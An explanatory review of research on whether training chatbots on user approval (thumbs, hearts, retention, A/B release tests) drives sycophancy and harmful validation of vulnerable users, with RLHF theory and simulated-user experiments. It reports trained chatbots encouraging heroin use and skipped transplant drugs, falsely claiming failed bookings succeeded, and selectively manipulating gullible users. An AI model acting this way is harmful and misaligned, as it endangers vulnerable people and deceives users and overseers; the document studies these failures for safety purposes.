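# Does user-satisfaction feedback reward AI models for harmful validation of vulnerable users?

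## How user feedback reaches a model, and what the question is

Companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI adjust the underlying models partly according to how users react. A user can press a thumbs-up button, choose between two drafts of an answer, or come back the next day. People also talk to chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and fears, and a reply that pleases them on these subjects can be bad for them. Researchers and companies therefore ask whether training on user satisfaction rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear, and whether vulnerable users bear most of the harm. The question drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because the update had made it too eager to please.

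### What companies record

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the most familiar form of user feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's interface as it was in May 2023, when users could give a reply either rating and add a written comment. Users who asked for a new reply could also say whether it was better, worse or the same. This comparison is a simple form of side-by-side choice, in which the user sees two replies and picks one.

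Most replies get no deliberate reaction from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users attach a heart to about one message in a thousand on Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. Behavioural data is far more plentiful, because every user produces some. Nie, Guan and colleagues, who built Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes of a reply (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). Retention metrics cover a longer period. Han and colleagues counted new users as retained if they were still active eight to fourteen days after their first day.

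Preference data often come from annotators whom companies pay to compare replies under written guidelines. These annotators are usually not the users whose chats they judge. Some conversations never enter training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out, but excludes business customers' chats by default.

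### Training and release

These signals act on a model by two routes. One runs through training, usually through some version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The starting point is a model that can already hold a conversation. It writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such picks engineers train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a numerical score *r* that depends on the reply and on the conversation before it. In the standard form, which Nie and colleagues also use, the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

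P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that people pick A is 50 per cent. If A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88 per cent. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If people picked agreeable replies more often in the comparisons, for whatever reason, those replies score higher, so training can favour agreement without anyone having to write a rule for it.

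Han and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions instead of annotators' ratings. They took a million replies from real conversations, oversampled so that a tenth had received a heart from the user, and trained the model to predict the hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave the prediction the most weight received 28 per cent more hearts than the version that gave it none. Its tone was more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It also began saying goodbye for no reason, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a chat. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people confide. The test did not track how users fared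 afterwards.

Other teams use user reactions less directly. Nie and colleagues judged predicted thumbs feedback unsuitable as a direct reward, in part because users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Their main reward came from annotators, and they used the predictions only to help choose which replies became training examples.

Feedback can also shape a model through release decisions, even if the model is never trained on it. In an A/B test, a company gives random groups of users different versions of a model and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a small A/B test that the company runs before releasing an update, in which it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Meta's character team ran seven-day tests, typically with a tenth of the traffic in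 each group, and judged them on two measures. "Breadth" was how regularly people used the characters. "Depth" was the mean usage per active user, so someone who used the characters ten times as much as another person added ten times as much to it.

A reward model can also serve as a release test. Han and colleagues ran their model for predicting hearts on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared its scores with the hearts that ten chatbot versions had received in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, and they recommend using the score to help decide whether to release a new version, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. A company could therefore leave user feedback out of a chatbot's training and still select for approval by releasing whichever candidate its users liked best.

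### Acknowledging a feeling and endorsing a plan

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. The term covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), for instance, distinguishes praising the user from repeating a user's false claim when the model demonstrably has the right answer. Neither is the same as kindness, as an invented example may help to show.

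A woman tells a chatbot that the tablets her psychiatrist prescribed make her feel dull. She says she has been well for months and will stop taking them tomorrow, and asks whether that sounds reasonable. The chatbot could say that months of dullness must be wearing and that it makes sense to want her sharpness back, but that stopping suddenly can bring an illness back, and suggest that she call her psychiatrist before she changes anything. Or it could say that she knows her body better than any doctor does and that stopping is a brave step.

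Both replies are warm and take her feeling seriously, but only the one that calls her brave endorses the plan. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic if the user has given a cue (a belief, a wish, a view of herself), the reply moves towards that cue, and in doing so it gives up some truth, scrutiny or needed correction. Acknowledging an emotional state can meet the first two conditions without the third. The rule also covers less obvious cases. A reply that skipped the praise and helped the woman draft a message telling her family she was off the tablets would proceed as if the decision were sound, which Li and colleagues call premise endorsement.

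Harmful validation means affirming a belief, plan or self-image in a way that leaves the person worse off. It overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same, because sycophancy under the rule from Li and colleagues depends on the quality of the reply, whereas harm depends on what happens to the person. For example, overpraising a hobbyist's poem is sycophantic but mostly harmless. Removing the warmth doesn't solve the problem either, because a colder system can hurt people whose distress comes from being disbelieved, as Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Situating Vulnerability*.

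A vulnerable user is a person whose condition or circumstances, such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts, isolation or youth, make harm from a reply more likely or more severe. A diagnosis alone does not determine whether someone is vulnerable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) defines vulnerability as a state of compromised capacity for full autonomy, and its classification scheme gives the lowest rating to someone with long-managed diabetes and to an introvert who prefers solitude. Xu and colleagues argue against fixed lists of vulnerable groups. Someone who is steady in January may be vulnerable in March, after a divorce or a lost job, and someone who is hard to mislead about facts may still be very vulnerable to attachment. They describe physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational kinds of vulnerable situation. The woman with the tablets shows one of their cues for the cognitive kind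 by asking a question to which she already has a preferred answer. Measurement is difficult for a company because it cannot look up which ratings came from vulnerable users if the same account moves in and out of that state.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a user's situation can matter when judging whether advice is safe. In its experiment, a language model rated the safety of health and financial advice from three leading chatbots. Without any information about the user, the model scored the advice about 5 out of 7. When told that the user was highly vulnerable, with several compounding problems such as debt, chronic illness and isolation, it scored the same advice about 3. The researchers did not validate the model's ratings against a large set of human ratings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. An annotator who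 compares two replies without knowing much about the user's life is in roughly the same position as the model when it had no information about the user.

Users who are not vulnerable are also at risk. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports lasting effects on the median user, so evidence that validation is harmful does not by itself show that vulnerable users bear most of the harm.

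### Approval at the time, welfare later

Suppose the woman presses thumbs-up on the reply that called her brave, then relapses three weeks later. The thumbs-up goes into the company's data that night, but the company probably has no record of the relapse, and certainly none linking it to that reply.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem. The outcomes that matter in personal advice, such as regret or progress towards a goal, arrive days or weeks after the conversation. Companies seldom measure them, and a company that did would still have to work out which of many replies had contributed. Training therefore relies on signals that are frequent and immediate. This does little harm for many requests. A user can tell at once whether code runs, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

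Retention has the advantage of being measured a week or two later, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot is good for its users, because people who have grown dependent on it also come back. Han and colleagues found that when the share of first-day replies with a heart rose by ten percentage points, the odds that the user was still active in the second week rose by 8 per cent. They took this as a reason to trust hearts, but it shows only that pleased users tend to come back. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update, describes a plan to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which raises the same doubt. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch some regrets, but it would still measure approval.

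### Four links and two explanations

For user feedback to produce harmful validation of vulnerable people, four things have to be true, and each of them could be false.

1. People approve of validation. They may not, or not reliably: Anderson and colleagues note that users have complained about overly affirming assistants as well as about cold ones.
2. Vulnerable people approve of validation when it harms them. Findings about people in general do not settle this. Anderson and colleagues cite press accounts of users in delusional spirals who voiced fear or asked for a sanity check, and such a person might have welcomed a contradiction.
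3. Companies count vulnerable people's feedback in a way that fails to protect them. Someone in crisis may press no button, and Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that feedback data may under-represent people with limited digital literacy or access. Meta's character team filters conversations for safety before training on them, which could remove some of the very conversations at issue.
4. Optimisation turns the approval into behaviour. Other rewards can hold it back. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model sometimes marked down justified refusals, and they relied on a separate safety reward to counter this.

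Two explanations of the harm differ on how vulnerable people's feedback counts. On the underweighting account, they are too few to affect the average much, so a model tuned to the majority's preference for affirmation affirms them too, even if they would have objected. On the active-selection account, vulnerable people reward the validation that harms them, and their approval trains the model to provide it.

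A company that looks only at overall figures can hardly tell whether vulnerable users prefer affirming replies or are outvoted when they reject them. Suppose one user in a hundred is vulnerable and everyone else picks the more affirming of two replies 60 per cent of the time. If vulnerable users pick it only 20 per cent of the time, it wins 59.6 per cent of all comparisons. If they pick it 90 per cent of the time, it wins 60.3 per cent.

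A reward model uses more than the total, because it scores each reply in the context of the conversation. The one Han and colleagues trained read up to ten earlier turns. With enough examples, it could learn that calling someone brave scores well specifically when the user has talked about quitting medication. Active selection requires the reward model to learn differences like this, and would lead to extra validation in conversations with signs of vulnerability. Under the underweighting explanation, the reward model misses these differences, so all users should get about the same amount of validation.

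The two accounts also call for different fixes. If vulnerable users object but their ratings are outnumbered in the average, giving those ratings more weight would protect them. If they approve of what harms them, more weight would make the problem worse, and a company would need a measure of how users are doing that doesn't depend on their approval.

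## Theory: when optimising for approval increases harmful validation

Both accounts rely on the fourth link, in which optimisation turns approval into behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when training on a reward makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often, and traced the cause to the comparisons from which the reward is learned. Their analysis treats raters as a single population. Other researchers have studied raters who want different things, and users whose judgment a chatbot has already changed.

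### How optimisation shifts behaviour

Take one prompt, x, in which the user reveals a false belief. The starting model, or base policy, gives each possible reply y a probability π_base(y | x), and each reply has a reward r(x, y). Training looks for new probabilities π that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the old ones:

maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

E_π is the average over replies from the new model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old and is zero if they are the same. The number β sets the strength of optimisation: the larger it is, the less the model pays for moving away from its starting point. This problem has an exact solution:

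π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Training multiplies the old probability of each reply by exp(βr), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the base model's replies endorse the false belief, the other 70 per cent correct it, and every endorsing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. By the formula that links scores to choices, this gap means that people pick the endorsing reply about 62 per cent of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of endorsing to correcting replies by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The ratio goes from 30:70 to about 49:70, so the share that endorses rises to about 41 per cent. That share is 54 per cent at β = 2 and 76 per cent at β = 4. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

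The general result is a theorem about covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in the share of endorsing replies = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z(x)

The covariance is computed over the base model's replies. Endorsement increases exactly when endorsing replies have a larger average weight exp(βr) than correcting replies. Because A has only two values, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the base model's share of endorsing replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of endorsing and correcting replies.

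The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the base model's replies endorse the belief, and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. If 1 per cent of the base model's replies endorsed the belief, the same gap of 0.5 at β = 1 would raise the share to 1.6 per cent. Optimising for approval therefore probably changes advice about a marriage or a medication more than it changes answers to arithmetic questions, because a model may give several quite different answers to the same personal question.

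When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so endorsement increases if endorsing replies have the higher average reward. Under stronger optimisation, comparing averages can give the wrong answer, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. For example, suppose every endorsing reply scores 1, while corrections score 0 nineteen times in twenty and 5 once in twenty. Endorsing replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.25, and at β = 0.5 training increases endorsement. At β = 1 the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the endorsements, and training reduces endorsement. A few very appealing endorsements can likewise outweigh many corrections that score better on average.

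A company can also use a reward model without more training, by drawing N replies from the base model and sending the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem for this method, called best-of-N. The change in the share of endorsing replies is N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of base replies that score no higher than the reply in question. Only the ranking matters, so even a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect. In the example, best-of-2 sends a correction only if both replies are corrections, so the share of endorsing replies rises from 30 to 51 per cent. With best-of-4, it rises to 76 per cent. Releasing whichever of several model versions users like best is a similar selection among models instead of replies.

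### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimisation amplifies an existing gap in reward, which in preference training comes from the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from scores. It can also be used in reverse to convert any win rate into a score difference, which equals the logarithm of the odds of winning.

Shapira and colleagues show that the comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which one reply endorses the user's belief and the other corrects it. Their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds that the endorsing reply wins:

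B(x) = average of log[P / (1 − P)] over mixed pairs

P is the share of people who prefer the endorsing reply in a given pair. If a Bradley–Terry model can represent people's preferences exactly, B equals the gap in average reward, and weak optimisation increases endorsement whenever B is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive when B is positive and large compared with the model's average error on these pairs.

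Even if people prefer endorsement most of the time, optimising for their approval does not necessarily increase harmful validation. Suppose nine in ten endorsing replies beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Endorsement then wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, but its average score in log-odds is about 0.09 lower than that of correction, because a heavy loss changes the score far more than a narrow win. Raters' strong rejection of a few very bad endorsements can therefore offset their mild preference for agreement.

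B could be positive because raters may like a reply that feels supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and so think the endorsing reply is correct. The second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent annotators' ratings. This matters a good deal for user feedback, because thumbs, hearts and side-by-side choices in a live product all come from the person who asked. Unlike the woman who wants to stop her tablets, an annotator reading her message has no particular wish for her to stop.

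The theory also yields a correction. During training, a company could subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops endorsement from increasing is:

λ* = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)}

In the example, the penalty is 0.5, the size of the gap, and the share of endorsing replies stays at 30 per cent. Among all policies that avoid an increase, the penalised one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so the model keeps as much as possible of what else it learned from the reward. But the penalty does not reduce the original 30 per cent. It also requires a reliable detector of endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that endorsement is often implicit and that training against a faulty detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. For personal plans, someone would also have to decide that the plan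 is bad for this particular person.

To see how common reward gaps are, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to be accurate, and scored them with three openly available reward models. The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N to a separate model. As N grew, the model endorsed the user's error more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on those with a negative gap. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

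These results support the mechanism, including the prediction that the same optimisation can reduce sycophancy where the reward favours correction, as it did on most prompts. The size of the gap is less certain, because instructions to support the user may also produce a more encouraging style, which a reward model could score higher whether or not the response is sycophantic. The questions were about matters such as whether muscle turns into fat, which are very different from what a user in distress might raise. The theorems assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, and training that reaches the exact optimum.

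### Averaging over raters who want different things

So far, P has been one number for everybody. In practice, raters' circumstances affect what they choose, and the reward model usually has no information about those circumstances. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such unseen influences hidden context. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the probability that it beats another possible reply, averaged over those alternatives and over all raters.

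A Borda count depends mostly on how often a reply wins, not on how much the result matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that 80 per cent of users are well off and lose one unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the others gains ten. Mentioning the grant adds an average of 1.2 units per user, yet it loses 80 per cent of the comparisons.

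By contrast, if users could rate the usefulness of each reply on a numerical scale, a reward model that predicted those ratings by ordinary regression would recover the average, and the poorer students' large gain would count in full. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average in every case from comparisons alone, however much data it has. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't solve the problem, because they don't record how strongly someone approves. A model that predicts them learns the share of people who approve, so a user whom a reply saved from a relapse counts no more than one who mildly liked it. However, giving strong preferences their full weight is not always safe. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a person in a delusional state may want agreement very badly.

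Later work has examined how much users can lose when their preferences are averaged into a single reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this reward as the preferences of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. They compare the average benefit that RLHF delivers with the best that any method could deliver if it knew what each user wanted. When there is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the worst-case shortfall grows exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. This result does not estimate the typical shortfall. They also note that if users are unlabelled and may each supply only one comparison, a method cannot sort them into groups and learn a reward for each. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found, using controlled preference data,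 that a single averaged reward systematically served minority groups worse.

### Two populations with 2 per cent vulnerable users

Whether averaging approval across all users hurts vulnerable users depends on which replies the vulnerable users approve of. Two invented populations illustrate this. In each, 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and validation harms them. The chatbot can give a candid reply or a validating one, and the figures are the shares of users who approve of each. In population A, for example, 70 per cent of other users and 40 per cent of vulnerable users approve of the candid reply, so its overall approval is 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.694.

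| Population | What the chatbot does | Majority | Vulnerable users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Candid with everyone | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.694 |
| A | Validates everyone | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.653 |
| A | Validates only vulnerable users | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.702 |
| B | Candid with everyone | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.698 |
| B | Validates everyone | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| B | Candid only with vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.747 |

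In population A, a chatbot that has to treat everyone alike gets more approval by being candid, because most users prefer candour. This protects vulnerable users who would approve of validation that harms them. Once the chatbot can tell users apart, it gets the most approval by validating exactly the people whom validation harms, which is called active selection. In population B, a chatbot that treats everyone alike gets more approval by validating them all, including vulnerable users who would prefer candour. This is called underweighting, and the ability to tell users apart would protect those vulnerable users.

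The objective that Shapira and colleagues analyse applies to each prompt separately, so tailoring can influence training even though it raises overall approval in population A by only 0.008. In a conversation that clearly reveals a vulnerable user, validation earns 0.40 more approval than candour. Weaker signs can also be enough, because validation earns more approval in any kind of conversation where more than one user in nine is vulnerable. A topic or turn of phrase a little over six times as common among vulnerable users as among others would raise their share from 2 per cent to that level. In population B, candour earns more approval only where more than one user in three is vulnerable, which takes a sign about 25 times as common among them. With these particular numbers, weak clues are enough to cause the harm in A, but the protection in B requires much stronger ones.

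Giving extra weight to vulnerable users' ratings can have opposite effects in the two populations. Suppose a company could identify those ratings and count each one seven times. In population A, this would switch a chatbot that treats everyone alike from candour to validation. In population B, it would change nothing, but counting each of them 25 times would restore candour. Hiding signs of vulnerability from the reward model would help in A but remove a possible safeguard in B.

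Real populations may fit neither case. If the majority rated replies as in B and vulnerable users rated them as in A, both groups would prefer validation and everyone would get it. Giving some users' ratings extra weight or tailoring replies by approval would not change that. Vulnerable users would fare worse only because the same reply does them more damage.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested the theory of mixed populations by training a small language model on the reactions of simulated users. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong from zero to 50 per cent. They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Before this training, the model endorsed 34 per cent of the posters whom readers had blamed. Training without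 any validation-seeking users left that figure about the same, and it rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of such users in the training population.

Because the model had no information about who wanted validation, it became more willing to endorse everyone. Asking the model to say directly if they were wrong gave posters little protection, as endorsement of those at fault rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for those at fault who made no request. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but it was more willing to endorse both. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model instead endorsed validation-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users who were at fault. Williams and colleagues had earlier found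 similar targeting in simulations, even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable.

The hidden-goal result complicates the choice between the two explanations. Underweighting should produce similar amounts of validation for everyone, but in this experiment a minority who approved of validation caused a uniform increase. A company that finds its chatbot validating all users equally therefore can't conclude that the majority asked for it. The minority may have had so much influence partly because the model rarely tried challenging replies during training, so the other users had few chances to reward them. The simulated users who wanted validation were not vulnerable in any other sense, and they made up 24.6 per cent of the standard mix, far more than the 2 per cent in the examples above. If the effect stayed proportional, a 2 per cent minority would add less than one percentage point.

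### When the chatbot has persuaded the user

All these models treat what users approve of as fixed, but a conversation can change a user's beliefs, and therefore which replies she approves of. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies this change in belief with a simple model of a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

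1. The user states an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 per cent chance that this is the opinion she states.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 0.6.
3. The chatbot reports on one piece. In an impartial round it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, true or false.
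4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts at 50 per cent is 60 per cent sure after one confirming report and 69 per cent after two. Once confirming reports outnumber contrary ones by twelve, she is more than 99 per cent sure. The more she leans towards a false belief, the more often she states it, and the more often a sycophantic chatbot confirms it. The chatbot supports whichever opinion she has just given, without aiming to persuade her of any particular one.

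Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several rates of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage.

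Two safeguards reduced the problem but did not remove it. In one, the chatbot could report only true evidence, but it could still mislead the user by choosing which truths to mention. In the other, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often. She was much harder to mislead, but when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, she still became certain of something false more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, she could easily spot the pattern and began to discount the replies. Some risk remained with both safeguards in place, and the chatbot misled the informed user more effectively with selective truths than with inventions, probably because selective truths were harder to detect.

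The model is narrow, because the user considers a single question and hears from a single source, with no friend or doctor to contradict it. She updates her beliefs ideally, but in the basic version she wrongly assumes from the start that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues treat her as an upper limit on how robust people can be, so if she can spiral, ordinary users can too.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, the chatbot draws examples that fit the user's current guess, and the user takes them for independent evidence. Across many users, each guess remains exactly as popular as before, so the group makes no progress towards the truth, but each person grows more confident. They also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to find the rule behind number sequences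 such as 2-4-6 (all three numbers were even). Among people who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Among those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Among those whose chatbot was instructed to praise their thinking, 11.8 per cent found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than flattery. The experiment used a low-stakes puzzle that few people would care deeply about.

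Neither model includes ratings, so the link to user feedback is an inference. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to replies she believes are true. At 50 per cent confidence in a false belief, she would approve of a correction about half the time. At 99 per cent, she would approve of it once in a hundred times. Although she is rating accuracy rather than flattery, the company would record her thumbs-down on the correct answer as support for validation. Ratings are therefore least reliable in conversations where the chatbot has already done the most harm. The informed user's growing scepticism suggests that a user who begins to suspect the chatbot could still give a useful thumbs-down.

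Persuasion could also turn population B into population A. In her first week, the woman who wants to stop her tablets might welcome a warning and rate it above encouragement. After the chatbot has agreed with her for a month, she might reject the same warning, and giving her ratings extra weight would then harm her instead of protecting her. Training may favour this change, because a user is easier to please once her preferences have shifted towards what the chatbot already does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses this incentive, which researchers had already identified in standard reinforcement learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a related loop, in which users' preferences drift towards a model's outputs while developers retrain the model on those preferences.

 

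A company may not be able to detect such a change from behaviour alone. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who repeatedly chooses among options and misperceives how well they turn out. They prove that if the misperception stays constant, her choices look exactly like those of a user who sees outcomes accurately and for whom the options really are that good. By analogy, someone who keeps returning to a chatbot because she wrongly believes it is helping could look the same in a retention metric as someone it does help. For confirmation bias, where the distortion grows with the strength of the belief, they leave open whether observation alone can identify the bias. They prove that an observer can identify it by making an option fail several times in a row and seeing whether the user gives it up. That test would be hard to justify with a person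 in crisis.

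## Training experiments with simulated users

Researchers can test the theory without putting anyone at risk by having a language model play the users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained small chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, a chatbot learned to give it to them and to behave well with everyone else.

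### How the training worked

Companies usually receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply rather than a choice between two replies. The researchers therefore used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only examples marked good or bad. They repeated a four-step cycle.

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users in 160 new situations per environment.
2. A second language model, with instructions to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
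3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, and the updated chatbot starts the next round.

The cycle continued until ratings stopped rising. The researchers then examined the version with the highest ratings, which is the one a company would probably choose. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already received some safety training. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations in four environments.

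| Environment | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs, gambling or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | A good mood after doing it, which the simulation supplied | To play down the risks |
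| Booking-assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool always fails out of sight | Not hearing about errors | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Political-questions | Asks for an opinion in words that hint at an ideology | Agreement with that ideology | To agree, however extreme the view |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also produced the ratings, except in action-advice, where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini. In therapy-talk, the instructions stated outright what the user wanted. For example, a user tempted to overspend "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The instructions also said that the user hated refusals and replies that felt scripted.

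### What changed in the therapy conversations

Before training, almost none of the chatbot's replies in therapy-talk were problematic. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became steadily more extreme. In one conversation, a chef who had promised his wife to stay clean after an overdose wrote that a food critic was coming that night and that heroin had helped him cook in the past. The trained chatbot called a small hit a great idea. A blog post of the same title by the researchers reports that when they had another model screen the therapy conversations for harm during training, the share it rejected eventually reached almost 100 per cent.

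In the Action-advice environment, a simulated transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The case is similar to that of the woman who wants to stop her tablets. The trained chatbot answers that the patient knows their own body best and could take a little break. The patient is undecided, so the chatbot does more than agree with a choice already made. Across the environment, training greatly increased how often simulated users went ahead with the harmful action.

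In a longer version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report similar increases in harm for Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In all these runs, every user was gameable, meaning a chatbot could win the user's positive feedback by harmful means. The researchers considered this assumption least realistic for therapy-talk, since many real people may prefer a difficult truth to encouragement they know is bad for them.

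### Two gameable users in a hundred

They therefore trained a chatbot on a mix of gameable and other users. Each therapy user now came with a note, like one a chatbot's memory feature might store, listing age, job, history and character traits. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Gameable users still gave high ratings for encouragement, but the others gave them when the chatbot told them not to give in, so a chatbot that encouraged everyone would have received poor ratings from most users.

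When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It was almost as harmful to gameable users as when they made up a much larger share. Williams and colleagues illustrated the difference with two versions of a man called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, who sent the trained chatbot exactly the same message. Mateo had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife, and he wanted to control his anger. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the harm he was causing and offered to explore the reasons for it. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

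This is active selection, as in the invented population A once the chatbot can tell users apart. The chatbot could please both groups, so the 98 per cent who preferred good advice did not protect the other 2 per cent. In the blog post, the researchers argue that the number of examples from gameable users probably matters more than their share, much as a model can learn about Paris from a tiny fraction of its training text. If so, a popular chatbot could learn to target far smaller groups. If it had ten million rated conversations and only one in 10,000 came from a gameable user, it would still have a thousand examples to learn from.

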